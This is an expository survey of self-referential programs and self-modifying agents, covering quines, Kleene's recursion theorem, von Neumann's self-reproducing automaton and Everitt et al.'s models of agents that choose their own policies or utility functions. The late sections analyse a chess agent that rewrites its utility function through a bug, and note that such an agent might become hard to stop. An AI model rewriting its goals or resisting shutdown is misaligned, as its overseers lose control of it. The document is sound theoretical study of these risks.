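# Self-referential decision procedures and self-modification: from agents that know their own code to systems changed by training

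## Agents, policies, code and memory

A self-referential decision procedure is a method of choosing actions that uses a description of itself. The standard case is a computer program that consults its own source code before it acts. An agent modifies itself when it acts to change how it will choose later, for instance by rewriting its code. The two subjects are related because an agent can hardly judge a change to itself without some account of what it is now and what it would become. Their theory draws on logic, computability theory and decision theory. But today's AI systems are mostly neural networks shaped by training, and it is not obvious how much of a theory about programs applies to them.

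Most formal models of rational choice leave out both self-reference and self-modification. They place the agent outside its environment, where it sends actions in and gets observations back but cannot affect its own workings. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, illustrates this with a man playing a video game, who sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller and never has to think about his own brain. The survey contrasts him with a robot that lives in the world it acts on, is made of the same parts as everything else there, and can therefore alter itself. The best-known formal agent of the video-game type is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which weighs all computable environments. AIXI is itself uncomputable, so none of those environments contains it.

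### Histories, policies and expected utility

The theory of self-modification nevertheless starts from the outside-agent model and adds to it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, set the model up as follows. At each time step $t$ the agent picks an action $a_t$ from a finite set, and the environment answers with a percept $e_t$: an observation, perhaps with a reward attached. The history before step $t$ is the sequence

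$$h = a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$$

and a policy $\pi$ is a function that gives an action for every possible history, including histories that never come about. Many practical systems use a simpler sort of policy, in which the action depends only on the latest observation. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, calls these memoryless. The word "policy" covers both, and it also covers rules that give probabilities over actions instead of a single action.

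A utility function $u$ gives each history a number between 0 and 1. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, that number is simply the latest reward. To score a whole unending history, Everitt and colleagues add up the utilities $u_t$ of its steps with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}u_t$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a utility of 1 counts in full at the first step, as 0.9 at the second and as about 0.35 at the eleventh. Discounting keeps the sum finite, at no more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 here. The steps from 50 onwards add less than 0.06 in total.

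The agent does not know which percepts will come. It has a belief, which gives a probability for each next percept after any history and action. The expected utility of a policy is the average of the discounted sum over all possible futures, weighted by the probabilities that the belief gives them if the agent follows that policy. Step by step, the value of taking action $a$ after history $h$ is

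$$Q^{\pi}(ha) = \mathbb{E}_{e}\left[u(hae) + \gamma V^{\pi}(hae)\right]$$

that is, the expected utility of the next step plus the discounted value $V^{\pi}$ of carrying on with $\pi$ from there. Suppose one action brings a utility of 1 at once with probability 0.3 and nothing afterwards, while another brings nothing now and 0.5 for certain one step later. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the values are 0.3 and 0.45, so it pays to wait. With $\gamma = 0.5$ waiting is worth only 0.25 and the gamble wins.

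The probabilities in this formula are the agent's own, so an agent with false beliefs can maximise expected utility and still do badly. The term $V^{\pi}$ also assumes that the agent will go on following $\pi$. This is always true in the outside-agent model, but an agent that can rewrite itself may stop following $\pi$, so the formula must be changed to cover that case.

### A program and the function it computes

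Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, define an agent as a function from histories to probabilities of actions, and point out that this ignores every mechanism that might produce the behaviour. A program is one such mechanism: a finite text that computes a policy. Different texts can compute the same policy. Take two programs for a thermostat that reads the temperature `t` in whole degrees:

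```
A:  if t < 20: heat, else: wait
B:  if t >= 20: wait, else: heat
```

A and B have different code but compute the same policy, because they give the same action at every temperature. An observer cannot tell from the heater alone which program is running and would have to read the code. Replacing A with B changes the thermostat's source code but not its behavior, so it does not count as self-modification if that term means a change in the agent's later policy.

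Rewrites of that sort can still be worth making. Everitt and colleagues mention changes that save computation time while leaving behaviour essentially the same. (A program that first counts to a million and then runs A has the same policy as A on paper, but in a cold house the delay may matter, and then a model of the situation has to include time.)

Every program that always delivers an action computes exactly one policy, but most policies are not computed by any program. Programs are finite texts, so they can all be put in a numbered list. We can then define a policy that differs from program 1 on the first possible history, from program 2 on the second, and so on down the list. This policy differs from every program on at least one history, so no program computes it. Everitt and colleagues face a similar problem when they let an agent's actions include the choice of its next policy. There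 are always more policies than such actions could pick out, so their agents choose among names of policies instead, and program texts are the natural names.

### Networks, weights and training

A neural network computes its output from a long list of numbers. In the networks that Gross describes, each layer multiplies its inputs by some of these numbers, adds others, and (except in the last layer) replaces any negative result with zero. The last layer produces one score per action, and the policy takes the action with the highest score. The thermostat fits into this form, by a construction that Gross uses for rules about whole numbers. Write $\mathrm{relu}(z)$ for $z$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and let

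$$\text{wait} = \mathrm{relu}(t-19) - \mathrm{relu}(t-20), \qquad \text{heat} = 0.5$$

At 19 degrees the score for waiting is 0, so the thermostat heats. At 20 degrees the score is 1, and at 25 it is 6 − 5 = 1, so the thermostat waits at both temperatures. This is the same policy that programs A and B follow, stored here in a few numbers.

Those numbers are the weights. They determine the network's response to every input, but, as with code, different numbers can produce the same responses. Swapping the two relu terms along with their signs changes no score, and neither does doubling everything that goes into one of them and halving what comes out. So a set of weights is one of many possible descriptions of the network's function, roughly as a program text is one of many possible descriptions of its policy. Usage varies a little. In USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which a US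 commission wrote for members of Congress, the weights and the added constants, or biases, are separate parts of a model's "parameters". Gross counts both as weights, and most discussions of frozen or updated weights mean both.

Training sets these numbers, usually by gradient descent. A training program measures the error in the network's outputs on some data, works out which direction each weight should move to reduce that error, moves all the weights slightly, and repeats. This program is separate from the network. The thermostat network does not change its weights when it turns a temperature into an action.

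Weights can be produced without gradient descent. In Gross's experiments, two large language models wrote the weights of small policy networks directly, as numbers in a text, from a description of the task. In all 18 runs, across three simulated environments, the first working network reached the highest success probability possible for any policy. Although the networks were small, and we shouldn't expect a language model to write out another language model this way, the distinction between code that someone writes and weights that training finds is less sharp than it seems.

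A large language model is a network of this general kind. It reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. In the terms above, the text so far is the history, the next token is the action, and the weights fix the policy. Because the pick is random, the same question can get different answers even when the weights haven't changed.

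### Weights, context and external memory

What a language model has to go on can sit in its weights, in its context window, or in storage outside both.

Training sets a model's weights, and they do not change in ordinary use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual cycle, in which a company trains a model, freezes it, evaluates it and releases it. The company makes any later changes in separate phases and releases them as a new version. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* notes that telling a model in a chat that it did a good job does not change its weights.

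Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, defines the context window as all the text a model can refer to when it generates a response, including the response itself. Its current flagship models take up to a million tokens, about three copies of *Moby-Dick* according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. A model can pick up a new rule from this text and apply it a moment later, which looks much like learning, but the rule is gone when the next conversation starts with an empty window. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) notes that longer context enlarges working memory but does not provide storage from one session to the next. Gross had to work around the same limit. The language model kept nothing between calls, so every request to repair a network had to include the network's current weights, a log of the earlier rounds and the latest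 feedback.

External memory is information stored outside the weights that persists between uses, such as notes, files, a database or a code repository. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes one example. The model outputs a request to create, read or change a file, and an ordinary application carries out the request on storage that the developer controls. A later session begins by reading the files back. A preference that a user states on Tuesday can therefore affect an answer on Thursday without any change to the weights, because the note has been put back into the context window.

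Surveys of the field make much the same distinctions. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) separates memory in the parameters, working memory in the context window, and explicit external memory. In *Learning to Remember*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) add that people can inspect, correct and delete what is in an external store, while information in weights is hard to locate and remove. The surveys differ on where to put a model's key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for text the model has already read. Han and colleagues group it with memory in the weights, whereas *AI Meets Brain* counts it as working memory. The second choice fits better when the question is what survives a conversation, since the cache normally does not.

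Companies keep the weights of current models frozen during use, but a network does not have to work that way. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists research designs that change parameters during use. In one, Google's Titans, a small memory module updates its own weights whenever it receives surprising input, while the main model stays frozen.

### Three questions and an ambiguous word

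Self-reference and self-modification raise three questions about agents of these various kinds:

1. Can an agent refer to its own description? A program that contained its whole text plus anything else would seem to be longer than itself, though quines, programs that construct their own source code, get around this.
2. If it can, does that let it model changes to itself, so that it can work out what it would do after a rewrite and how much utility would follow?
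3. Are the changes that training makes to a neural network changes of the same kind?

The third question is ambiguous because "the agent" can mean the trained network alone or the network together with the algorithm that trains it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines a training algorithm by a map that takes an initial agent and a set of data and returns an agent, so training is outside the agent. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), which deals with several reinforcement learners acting together, counts the learning algorithm as part of the agent.

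Suppose the thermostat is a network, and a training program lowers its threshold when people complain of the heat. By the end of the summer it heats below 18 degrees where it used to heat below 20. If the agent is the network, its policy has changed. If the agent includes the training program, write $\theta(h)$ for the weights which that program produces from the history $h$ of temperatures and complaints, and $o$ for the latest temperature. The whole system then acts according to

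$$\lambda(h) = \pi_{\theta(h)}(o)$$

and $\lambda$ is a function from histories to actions, so it is a policy too, and it was the same one in spring as in autumn. Abel and colleagues take this wider view. The state of an agent, as they define it, includes its weights and its update rules, and all learning folds into one fixed rule for moving from state to state. Everitt and colleagues treat Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the same way: its choice of action in a given situation evolves with experience, but it follows a single policy over histories throughout.

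Modellers have some freedom in where they draw the boundary between agent and environment. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) considers a step that processes observations before they reach a learning algorithm, which can count as part of either the environment or the agent. Many algorithms run identically either way, but the optimal values they are supposed to learn generally differ. Similarly, a language-model agent's files of notes can count as part of the agent or as part of the environment it reads.

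*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a system is an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. If a heater were altered to cool the room, an existing thermostat would carry on as before, so it fails this test. The thermostat and its designers together pass, because the designers would have built it differently had they known of the alteration. Kenton and colleagues also count the reinforcement learning process as an agent, but say that the frozen policy it produces is generally not one. A language model with frozen weights may be an exception if it reads in its context window that the heater now cools the room and chooses differently as a result.

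## How a program can use its own description

A program can't be given a complete description of itself by storing a copy of its text inside it. The copy would be part of the program, so it would have to include a copy of itself, and so on without end.

Writing a second program that prints the first does not help either. Hadzilacos (2025) points out in the lecture notes *Recursion Theorem* that a machine that prints the code of M does not print its own code, which is a different text. The solution is for the program to compute its text instead of storing it.

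### A program that prints itself

This line of Python is a quine:

```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

It has 41 characters. The 21 characters between the quotation marks are a template, which looks like the program except that it has a gap, written `%r`, where the template itself ought to be. The expression `s % s` fills the gap in the template with the template. (The code `%r` makes Python put quotation marks around whatever it inserts, and a double percent sign in the template becomes a single one in the result.)

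When the program runs, Python does the following:

1. It stores the template under the name `s`.
2. It begins a new text by copying the template as far as the gap, which gives `s = `.
3. It writes the template into the gap, in quotation marks, which gives `s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'`.
4. It copies the rest of the template, which adds `; print(s % s)`.
5. It prints the result, which is the original line, character for character.

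The template contains a gap instead of a copy of itself, so there is no regress. The program uses the template twice, as the pattern with the gap and as the text that fills the gap.

Printing is incidental. A program can give the finished text a name and then do anything with it that it could do with any other text:

```
s = 's = %r; me = s %% s; print(len(me))'; me = s % s; print(len(me))
```

This program constructs its own source code, names it `me` and prints its length, which is 69. It could just as well search the text, edit it or run it.

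### The recursion theorem

Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that the same thing is possible in every general-purpose system of programs, so it doesn't depend on Python's string formatting. The notation $\varphi_e(x)$ means the output of program $e$ on input $x$, which is undefined if the program never stops. Program texts are finite strings, so they can also be inputs.

The proof needs one tool, the s-m-n theorem, whose odd name comes from the indices in Kleene's notation. It provides a computable function $S$ such that, for every two-input program $e$,

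$$\varphi_{S(e,y)}(x) = \varphi_e(y,x)$$

The function $S$ takes the text of a program $e$ and a value $y$, and produces the text of a program that runs $e$ with $y$ already filled in as the first input. If $e$ multiplies two numbers, $S(e,3)$ is a program that triples a number. $S$ always finishes because it only edits text and does not run $e$.

Now let $F$ be any computable function of two inputs. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) suggests thinking of the first input as code and the second as data. Kleene's second recursion theorem states that there is a program $p$ with

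$$\varphi_p(x) = F(p,x) \quad \text{for every } x$$

So we can write $F$ as if it will receive the text of the finished program as input, and the theorem supplies a program for which this is true.

The proof takes two lines in Moschovakis (2010), in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*. The function that sends $t$ and $x$ to $F(S(t,t),x)$ is computable, so some program $e$ computes it. Let $p = S(e,e)$. Then

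$$\varphi_p(x) = \varphi_{S(e,e)}(x) = \varphi_e(e,x) = F(S(e,e),x) = F(p,x)$$

The second equality follows from the s-m-n theorem, and the third from the definition of $e$ with $t = e$. In the quine, $e$ corresponds to the template with a gap, $S$ to the operation that fills the gap, and $S(e,e)$ to `s % s`. If $F$ returns its first input, $p$ is a quine. According to Moschovakis, some of Kleene's students asked how he had found the proof, and he replied that he had just "fiddled around" with the s-m-n property. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) remarks that Kleene had in essence constructed a self-reproducing program before anyone had built a computer.

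The proof gives a procedure that a program can follow to turn the text of $F$ into the text of $p$. Hadzilacos therefore uses the theorem to justify an extra instruction, GetSelf, which gives a program its own code. In his main example, $F(M,x)$ is 1 if $x$ is 0, and otherwise $F$ runs program $M$ on $x-1$ and multiplies the result by $x$. If $M$ always outputs 3, the result for positive $x$ is $3x$. If $M$ adds one to its input, the result is $x^2$. If $M$ is the program $p$ from the theorem, the result is the factorial of $x$, because $p$ calls itself on smaller and smaller numbers until it reaches 0.

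An agent's input is its history $h$, so a policy that depends on its own program has the form

$$p(h) = F(\text{code of } p,\ h)$$

A program that satisfies this equation may still run forever without acting. Suppose a thermostat first runs its own code for the temperatures one degree above and below the current one. Each of those runs must first do the same for its own neighbouring temperatures, so the thermostat never chooses whether to heat or wait. If $F$ runs $p$ on the same input and adds 1, the equation becomes $\varphi_p(x) = \varphi_p(x) + 1$, which no number satisfies, so the program runs forever.

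Hartley Rogers's version of the theorem concerns procedures that rewrite programs. Let $f$ be a procedure that turns any program text into some program text and always finishes. Then there is a program $e$ with $\varphi_e = \varphi_{f(e)}$, which means that $e$ and $f(e)$ behave the same way, though their texts may differ. This follows from Kleene's version if $F(e,x)$ is the output of program $f(e)$ on $x$. Every such rewriting procedure therefore leaves the behaviour of at least one program unchanged.

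### Simulating oneself

A program that has its own code can run it in an interpreter. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) build a theory of self-improvement on this ability in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. Their simulator runs a given program for at most $T$ steps and returns a record of the run. By the recursion theorem, some program applies this simulator to its own text. They say the limit $T$ is essential because the theorem requires a function that always gives an answer. Rogers's version, which they use, does require this. Kleene's version, as Moschovakis states it, also covers functions that sometimes give no answer, so the limit's real purpose is to make sure the self-simulating program stops.

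Such a program cannot find out what it is about to do by simulating itself, because the simulation stops before it reaches the decision. Suppose the program needs 100 steps to construct its own text, each simulated step takes 10 real steps, $T$ is 1,000, and the program makes a decision after the simulation ends. The decision comes after step 10,100, but the record covers only the first 1,000 steps. In the first 100 of these, the program constructs its text, and in the other 900 it simulates the first 90 steps of that construction. A larger $T$ does not help, because the record always stops at step $T$ and the decision always comes after step $100 + 10T$.

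A program that stops cannot completely simulate its own run step by step before it does, however many steps the run takes. Such a simulation takes at least as many steps as the run it reproduces. If the run lasted $n$ steps, the simulation alone would need at least $n$ steps, leaving none for setting it up.

A program can sometimes predict what it will do by reading its own code. For example, if its last line is "wait" and nothing can skip that line, it can predict that it will wait. But no prediction method works for all programs. For any method that always gives an answer, the recursion theorem shows that some program applies the method to its own code and then does the opposite of what the method predicts. Hadzilacos uses this argument to show that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program accepts the input. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov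 and colleagues, 2026) uses it to build proposed updates that are good if a checker rejects them and bad if it accepts them.

Self-simulation is more useful for runs other than the current one. The factorial program gets its answer by running its own code on a smaller number. A program can also edit its text before simulating it, to determine what a changed version would do within the first $T$ steps.

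### Von Neumann's automaton

Ten years after Kleene's theorem, John von Neumann found much the same construction for machines that build machines. In his 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, he imagined a machine floating in a reservoir of loose parts, of perhaps a dozen kinds, and asked whether it could assemble another machine exactly like itself. His construction makes this possible, even though a machine that builds another seems to need a full plan of it plus the tools for the job, and so should be the more complicated of the two.

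Von Neumann's design has three working parts:

- The constructor, A, builds whatever machine an instruction describes.
- The copier, B, duplicates any instruction without acting on it.
- The controller, C, has A build a machine from an instruction, has B copy the instruction, inserts the copy into the new machine and sets that machine loose.

The three together make up D. Inserting an instruction that describes D into D produces a machine that builds a new D, copies the instruction and puts the copy inside the new D, which makes another machine just like itself.

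The instruction describes only D without the instruction inserted, so it doesn't have to describe itself. The copier makes the offspring's copy of the instruction. *From Idea to Reality*, a historical account of such machines, explains that they avoid an infinite regress by using the description both as a plan to follow and as an object to copy. Zhang and colleagues match the parts to those of the Python quine, where `%r` acts as the copier and the expression that expands the template acts as the constructor. Von Neumann also pointed out that the order of events causes no problem, because D is complete before anyone writes the instruction, and inserting the instruction doesn't alter D.

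McMullin, Taylor and von Kamp, in *Who Needs Genomes?*, give von Neumann's two reasons for having a machine copy itself from a description rather than by inspecting itself. A working machine may change while it is being copied, and it is hard to examine the inside of a solid object without taking it apart. Neither reason applies to most software. In Tierra, Tom Ray's simulation of evolving programs, each program normally reproduces by copying its own image from one stretch of memory to another, with no separate description.

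### Descriptions that go out of date

If a machine carries a separate description of itself, either the machine or the description can change. Suppose von Neumann's machine also carries some extra equipment F, which its instruction describes along with D. If an accident changes the description of F, the next machine has the altered equipment and an instruction that matches it, and its descendants inherit both. If the accident damages F itself, the instruction still describes the old F, so the machine carries a false description of itself and its offspring have the old F.

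The same thing happens to programs. Here is the self-describing part of a thermostat that heats below `limit`:

```
s = 's = %r; limit = 20; me = s %% s'; limit = 20; me = s % s
```

The limit occurs once in the template and once in the working code. Someone who wants to lower it to 18 can edit either or both:

| Edit | The thermostat now heats below | The limit according to `me` | A successor started from `me` heats below |
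|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Working code only | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| Template only | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| Both | 18 | 18 | 18 |

If someone edited only the working code, a thermostat that used `me` to evaluate a rewrite would be evaluating changes to a program that is no longer running. It would also lose the lower limit as soon as it replaced itself. If someone edited only the template, `me` would describe the successor correctly but not the present program. The quine construction guarantees a correct description only if the template and the working code agree to begin with, and running the program does not check that they do. As McMullin and colleagues note, von Neumann's machine copies itself accurately because its designer first worked out the machine and then deliberately wrote an instruction to fit it.

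A description's accuracy also depends on how the machine reads it. Von Neumann held that a change in the description of the constructor would leave the offspring sterile, because they would misread their instructions. McMullin and colleagues thought that some of these offspring might survive, and tested this in Tierra with programs that reproduced from a coded description. A lookup table translated each word of the description into a word of the program, and the description itself specified the table. Programs with altered tables appeared and bred true. When the researchers transplanted the description from a distant descendant with an altered table into the original ancestor, the ancestor could not rebuild the descendant, because it translated the same words with a different table. An agent that changes the part of itself that interprets its description may therefore have to re-encode the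 description, even if nothing else it describes has changed.

Deriving a new description from the working part after each change solves both problems. Zhang and colleagues build this step into their formal editing operation, which alters a program's body and then computes a new description of the altered body.

### Stored copies, quines and files

In practice, a program rarely needs a quine. It needs one only if it must have its complete text and can't get it from anywhere else. If a thermostat rewrites only its temperature rule, it can store the text of that rule as an ordinary string. The string doesn't have to contain itself, because it describes only one part of the program. The drawback is that the thermostat has no description of the rest of its program, including the code that does the rewriting. Von Neumann's instruction is also a stored description of only part of the machine, and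 it is sufficient for reproducing the whole machine only because the copier duplicates it.

A quine's description covers the whole program, but this makes the program larger and more fragile. Zhang and colleagues point out that every new function has to appear twice, in the body and in the description, and that random damage easily breaks the match between them.

Ordinary software usually reads its source from a file. In Python a single instruction does it:

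```
me = open(__file__).read()
```

A program that reads its own source file gets its whole text, including the instruction to read the file. This causes no regress because the text is stored outside the running program. But the file may not match the code that is running. Python loads the source when the program starts, so if someone edits the file later, the program continues to run the old code, while the file describes what will run next time. Anyone who can replace the file can also give the program a false description of itself.

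The mismatch disappears if the machine executes the same text it inspects. *Fixed-point tile sets and their applications* (2009) uses such a machine, whose program is written on its own tape, and notes that the machine can legitimately read the program there. Editing that text changes the machine's behaviour, because there is no separate copy that could differ from it.

### Does self-modification require a separate description?

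Kleene's theorem shows that programs can have a body and a description that generates it. Zhang and colleagues try to prove that this structure is both enough for a program to rewrite itself completely and, under certain assumptions, unavoidable. Their programs have the form

$$e = d(H) \parallel H$$

which is to say that the text consists of a description $d(H)$ followed by the body $H$. The body contains a kernel (the simulator, the machinery that recovers the full text, and a controller), a block of settings, and a payload that can hold anything. The settings specify an evaluator $V$, a modifier $M$ and the step limit $T$. At each stage the program simulates its own text for up to $T$ steps, $V$ assesses the record, and $M$ computes the successor's text:

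$$e' = M(V(f_T(e)))$$

where $f_T$ is the simulator and each function passes the original text along to the next. The successor then runs in the program's place.

According to their completeness theorem, any program of this kind can be turned into any text in a finite number of such steps, and every program on the way still has the two-part form. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier that tries every possible payload in turn. The target text eventually appears in the payload, and one more step, with a modifier that outputs the target, installs it. Replacing the kernel is more delicate because the kernel itself carries out the replacement. The program first puts the new kernel in the payload, then redirects control to it, and finally overwrites the old one.

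The theorem as worded is too strong. A step is defined as running the evaluator and modifier that the program already has, so each program has exactly one successor. If the modifier returns every text unchanged, the program never reaches any text other than its own. The proof supports the weaker claim that, with a suitable evaluator and modifier, the two-part structure itself puts no text out of reach.

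That matters for a corollary about safety. The corollary holds that a rule in a program's own source can never be structurally guaranteed, because some series of steps rewrites it, and that unconditional protection requires a barrier outside the program. On the weaker reading, the rule may survive indefinitely if the actual modifier never touches it, but someone would still have to show that neither this modifier nor any later one will.

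Conversely, the necessity theorem shows that certain programs must have a body, a separate description that generates the body, and an interpreter for the description. It applies to any finite program that can write any content into any region of its source, leave the rest alone and keep this ability afterwards. The program must also be self-contained, meaning that nothing outside supplies it with its own source, and its changes must be directed, meaning that it computes each edit itself. This excludes random mutations and edits by other people, but allows rewards from outside.

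The argument starts with a program whose successor is an unchanged copy of itself. To write that successor, the program must be able to output its complete source. It cannot store a literal copy of that source, because the copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. It must therefore generate the source from a description.

The condition is too broad as stated, because a program that writes arbitrary content into its kernel might write gibberish and lose its abilities. It has to mean edits that leave a working program. A more serious problem is that the proof assumes that an edit means writing out the entire new text. A program with write access to its own memory can replace one instruction at a known address without reading or changing the others. The ordinary Tierra programs go further and copy themselves completely, with no separate description.

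Zhang and colleagues could reply that readable memory supplies a program's code from outside, since they exclude hardware that gives a program its own code and operators who feed a model its own weights. Whether the theorem applies then depends on what counts as part of the program and what counts as part of the machine that runs it. The theorem does not cover an ordinary program that can read and write its own source file, and such a program can rewrite itself without a quine.

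The theorems also do not show that a program of this kind improves. Zhang and colleagues prove separately that no procedure can decide, for every possible successor, whether it reaches a given level of performance. They conjecture that only systems with this structure can keep improving themselves without human help, but they do not find evidence that current language models have this structure. They also leave open how small such a system could be, and whether the capacity for self-improvement would appear suddenly or gradually as a system's model of itself became more accurate.

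## How an agent can evaluate changes to itself

A program that can edit its own code and run the result must decide which edits to keep. Expected utility is the natural standard, but an edit may also change the utility function, and the old and new functions can then assign very different values to the same edit.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argued that an agent will judge changes to itself by its current utility function. A faster algorithm improves all of the agent's future performance, but a small change to its goals makes it act badly from then on, as judged by its current goals. For example, a book-loving agent given the goal of burning books will work against what it used to want. Omohundro therefore expected almost every sufficiently powerful system to protect its utility function.

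This assumes that the agent foresees what a rewrite will do and judges the result by its present goals. Everitt and colleagues built a formal model in which either assumption can fail, and found that both are necessary.

### Actions that choose the next policy

In the model of Everitt and colleagues, every action has two parts:

$$a_t = (w_t,\ p_{t+1})$$

The worldly part $w_t$ acts on the environment, for example by moving a chess piece. The other part, $p_{t+1}$, is the name of the policy that will choose the next action. A fixed map $\iota$ turns names into policies, so $\pi_{t+1} = \iota(p_{t+1})$. An agent that picks the name of its current policy stays as it is. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) had used much the same set-up, with policies that output both an action and the next policy, under fixed limits on time and memory.

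The agent chooses among names because there are always more policies than its actions could pick out. So some policies lack a name, just as some have no program. Histories now record the names the agent picked, so we can define a policy $\delta$ that works against every name. If the agent picked the name $p$ at the first step, then at the second step $\delta$ takes a different worldly action from the one $\iota(p)$ would take there. This policy differs from $\iota(p)$ for every name $p$, so it has no name.

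Everitt and colleagues prove that even when some policies lack names, we can always add a name for an optimal policy. At each step, this policy takes the best worldly action and then selects the name we added for it. If the names are program texts, a program that implements this policy has to output its own text at every step, which the recursion theorem guarantees a program can do.

In a second version of the model, the agent picks its next utility function $u_{t+1}$ instead of its next policy, and its later self acts optimally for $u_{t+1}$. This is no more restrictive than picking a policy, because any ordinary policy $\pi$ is optimal for the utility function that gives 1 when the latest action is the one $\pi$ would take, and 0 otherwise.

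Both versions assume modification-independence, meaning that utilities and beliefs depend on actions in the world and percepts, but not on which names or utility functions the agent picked. A rewrite therefore brings no direct reward or penalty, and the environment does not respond to it, so it matters only through what the agent does later. A designer could instead write a utility function that punishes self-modification, but it might be hard to punish harmful changes while still permitting, say, a faster version of the same program.

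### Three value functions

To evaluate a possible action, the agent needs a utility function to score the results and an assumption about which policy will act afterwards. Everitt and colleagues compare three combinations. Let $t$ be the step at which the agent is deciding, $a_k$ an action at that step or a later one, and $\pi$ the policy under evaluation. The *hedonistic*, *ignorant* and *realistic* values of $a_k$ are, in that order,

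$$Q^{\mathrm{he},\pi}(ha_k) = \mathbb{E}_{e_k}\left[u_{k+1}(ha_ke_k) + \gamma V^{\mathrm{he},\pi}(ha_ke_k)\right]$$

$$Q_t^{\mathrm{ig},\pi}(ha_k) = \mathbb{E}_{e_k}\left[u_t(ha_ke_k) + \gamma V_t^{\mathrm{ig},\pi}(ha_ke_k)\right]$$

$$Q_t^{\mathrm{re}}(ha_k) = \mathbb{E}_{e_k}\left[u_t(ha_ke_k) + \gamma V_t^{\mathrm{re},\pi_{k+1}}(ha_ke_k)\right]$$

Here $u_t$ is the utility function the agent has while deciding, and $u_{k+1}$ and $\pi_{k+1}$ are the utility function and policy that action $a_k$ installs. As before, $V^\pi$ is the value of the action that $\pi$ takes next. The formulas differ only in those subscripts and superscripts, but the agents that maximise them behave very differently.

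Everitt and colleagues describe a chess program that sends its moves as text and receives the state of the game and a reward. Its utility is the latest reward. Because of a bug, the text interface also accepts a command that replaces the program's utility function with the constant 1.

To put numbers on this, suppose that honest play earns 0.5 a step by the original utility function. Sending the command doesn't spoil the current step, which still earns 0.5, but the rewritten program no longer has any reason to play well and earns only 0.1 a step from then on, again by the original function. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the values are:

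| Value function | Rewrite the utility function | Keep playing |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ | $0.5/(1-0.9) = 5$ |
| Ignorant | $0.5/(1-0.9) = 5$ | $0.5/(1-0.9) = 5$ |
| Realistic | $0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.1/(1-0.9) = 1.4$ | $0.5/(1-0.9) = 5$ |

The hedonistic agent scores each step with the function it has just installed, so it gets a score of 1 at every step after the rewrite. The ignorant agent scores with the original function but expects to go on playing as well as before. The realistic agent also uses the original function, but takes into account that its successor will play badly.

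### What the three kinds of agent do

**Hedonistic agents rewrite their goals.** Everitt and colleagues prove (Theorem 14) that installing the constant utility function 1 at every step is optimal for the hedonistic value function. No discounted sum of utilities can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, and this policy reaches that limit after any history, whatever the agent does in the world. The same holds even if the formula is changed so that the agent correctly predicts its later policies. Foresight alone therefore does not protect the original goal. At worst, according to Everitt and colleagues, the agent ends up caring only about surviving to enjoy its utility of 1, which could make it hard to stop. It might equally not mind being shut down.

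**Ignorant agents are indifferent to which successor they install.** Theorem 15 states that two policies have the same ignorant value if they are identical except that they install different successors after one particular history. In the ignorant formula, the policy under evaluation chooses all the later actions, so the successor never acts. The successor's name appears in the history, but beliefs and utilities don't depend on it, and the theorem considers only policies that don't depend on it either. The calculation therefore gives the same future in both cases.

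An agent like this could replace its program with one that damages its own circuits, and whether it did would depend on how it breaks ties. Knowing about self-modification doesn't necessarily help, because an agent may accurately model the effects of a rewrite and still maximise a value function that leaves them out.

**Realistic agents make only harmless changes.** Theorem 16 states that if the first policy $\pi_1$ is optimal for the realistic value function, then at every step $t$ and for every history $h$ that the agent actually reaches,

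$$Q_1^{\mathrm{re}}(h\,\pi_t(h)) = Q_1^{\mathrm{re}}(h\,\pi_1(h))$$

In words, whatever policy the agent has by then, its next action is as good as the one $\pi_1$ would have taken, judged by the original utility function. The proof goes step by step:

1. The first action is optimal by assumption.
2. Suppose the action at step $t$ is optimal too, and that it consists of a worldly part $w_t$ and a successor $\pi_{t+1}$.
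3. If $\pi_{t+1}$ would act suboptimally after some percept, the agent could have done better by taking the same $w_t$ and installing $\pi_1$ instead. The worldly effects would be the same, $\pi_1$ does at least as well after every percept and strictly better after that one, and the belief gives every percept a positive probability.
4. The action at step $t$ would then not have been optimal, which contradicts step 2. So $\pi_{t+1}$ acts optimally after every percept.

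Everitt and colleagues say it is nearly a tautology that a realistic agent performs well, because they measure performance by the same expected utility that the agent maximises. The theorem also shows that the agent's successors perform well, although $\pi_1$ itself chooses only the first action.

The guarantee covers only histories that the agent reaches. A chess program that always opens with the king's pawn could install a successor that plays terribly after a queen's-pawn opening, since it calculates that this would not worsen its results. If someone else then set up a queen's-pawn position, the theorem would not guarantee that the successor plays well.

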